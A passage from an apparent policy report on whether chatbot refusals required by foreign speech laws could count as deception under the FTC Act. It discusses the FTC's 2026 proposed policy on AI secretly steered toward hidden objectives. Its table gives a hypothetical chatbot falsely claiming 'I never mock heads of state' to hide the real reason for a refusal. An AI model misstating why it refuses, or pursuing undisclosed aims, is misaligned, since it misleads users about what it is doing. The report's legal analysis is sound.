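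The letter relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson argued that customers in the United States would not expect a company to censor them just to please another government, so doing this may deceive them. Failing to disclose the foreign government's role prominently could deceive them further. He also suggested that applying a foreign country's rules to Americans outside that country might be unfair, even if the company disclosed it.

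Ferguson was particularly concerned that companies would apply one policy everywhere to simplify compliance. Some Chinese chatbots appear to do this, since Ablove's team found that their filters also applied to users abroad. But in the letter he criticized the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and did not mention China's chatbot rules or Thailand's insult law.

The letter was a warning, not a ruling. It shows that a company that once had to worry only about foreign regulators when it removed content now also has to consider its own government's reaction.

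### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader policy on companies that steer their AI systems towards hidden objectives. President Trump had directed it to write one in an executive order the previous December. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC, 2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as still under review after that date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

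According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC considers AI companies to have promised customers "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems will try to do what users ask. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue a different aim, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its customers. Ordinary chatbot mistakes don't count as deception, because nobody designed the system to make them.

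The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) deals mainly with American state laws. According to an extract from the proposal, steering a system to comply with a state law can still be deceptive. The main example is Colorado's AI law, which the agency fears will lead companies to alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination. A company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

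If obeying Colorado's law is not a defence, obeying Thailand's probably isn't either. The proposal and the 2025 letter therefore give providers a reason to avoid applying foreign restrictions to American users and to explain any that remain.

Critics doubt that the policy itself is neutral. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a former head of the agency's policy planning office, points out that the policy's examples of hidden ideology all concern left-wing aims. A footnote exempts limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed argues that the same rule should apply to every undisclosed aim. Many requests, such as those for marriage advice or a view on a disputed historical question, also have no single accurate answer against which to measure distortion.

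*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) makes a different criticism, that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board found models that refused to criticize certain governments.

*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the think tank FDD, asks the FTC to consider foreign influence too. It argues that it can be deceptive to omit that an answer relies heavily on an adversarial government's media, and it proposes labelling such answers. This is feasible when a chatbot cites a state news site it has just searched, but much harder when the influence comes from training data, because the developer usually can't trace an answer to particular documents. Labelling only media from America's adversaries would also fail to apply one standard to all governments, since friendly states run news outlets as well.

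### Can a lawful refusal be deceptive in another country?

A refusal that Thai law requires could count as deception in the United States, mainly because of what the company told American users or failed to tell them. The FTC usually considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices.

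Suppose a provider blocks limericks about the Thai king worldwide because a separate Thai version would cost too much. A user in Ohio asks for one. The legal risk depends heavily on the reply:

| Reply to the user in Ohio | How strong is a deception claim? |
|---|---|
| "I never mock heads of state," although the chatbot mocks Charles III | Fairly strong, because the statement is false |
| "I can't help with that" | Uncertain, because the FTC would have to show that the omission misled users and mattered to them |
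| "We apply Thailand's royal insult law to all users" | Weak, because the company has disclosed the reason |

The footnote that exempts some refusals probably wouldn't help this provider. The First Amendment protects mockery of a foreign king, so the exemption doesn't cover the limerick. It doesn't cover most Holocaust denial either, since that is also lawful in the United States. A provider that refuses to write Holocaust denial there should not cite German law as the reason unless it is.

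Full disclosure might not settle the question, because Ferguson also argues that applying foreign rules to Americans is unfair. ICLE, a research centre that studies law and economics, doubts that an unfairness claim over a chatbot's answers would succeed. The FTC would have to treat speech as the injury, which conflicts with the First Amendment. It would also have to show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, but the user in Ohio could try another chatbot.

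An earlier American case, *Zhang v. Baidu*, supports the same conclusion. Activists sued the Chinese search engine in New York for leaving pro-democracy material out of its results. The court held that applying a state anti-discrimination law to those results would conflict with Baidu's editorial discretion. If that reasoning extends to chatbots, American law may protect a company's decision to leave out criticism of a government but still punish the company for lying about that decision.

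Disclaimers about mistakes are unlikely to be enough. ICLE notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI all warn users that answers may be wrong, but a warning about accidental errors doesn't disclose a deliberate restriction. Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether even a general statement that a system complies with applicable law would satisfy the FTC. A notice on the refusal itself would be safer and more useful.

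A user in Bangkok would find the same refusal much harder to challenge. The FTC Act can cover foreign consumers if important conduct takes place in the United States, but little about the refusal would be deceptive if the company gave clear notice of it. The company can obey both Thai law, which requires it to withhold the insult, and American law, which requires it not to mislead people about what it has done. Sayyed makes the same argument about Colorado's law, because deception depends on a mismatch between what a company says and what it does.

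The two laws would conflict if Thailand banned the notice as well as the limerick. The provider could avoid most of the risk under American law by confining the restriction to Thailand, but an American tourist in Bangkok might still receive an unexplained refusal. A general warning to travellers, published outside Thailand, would reduce the chance of misleading them.

Outsiders would struggle to prove that a foreign law caused a refusal, since even the Oversight Board could not identify the cause of the refusals it received. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its Section 6(b) power to demand information from companies and find out whether hidden steering occurs. If the demand covered foreign governments' requests and the instructions used in post-training, it could show whether any provider had deliberately applied another country's speech law to Americans.
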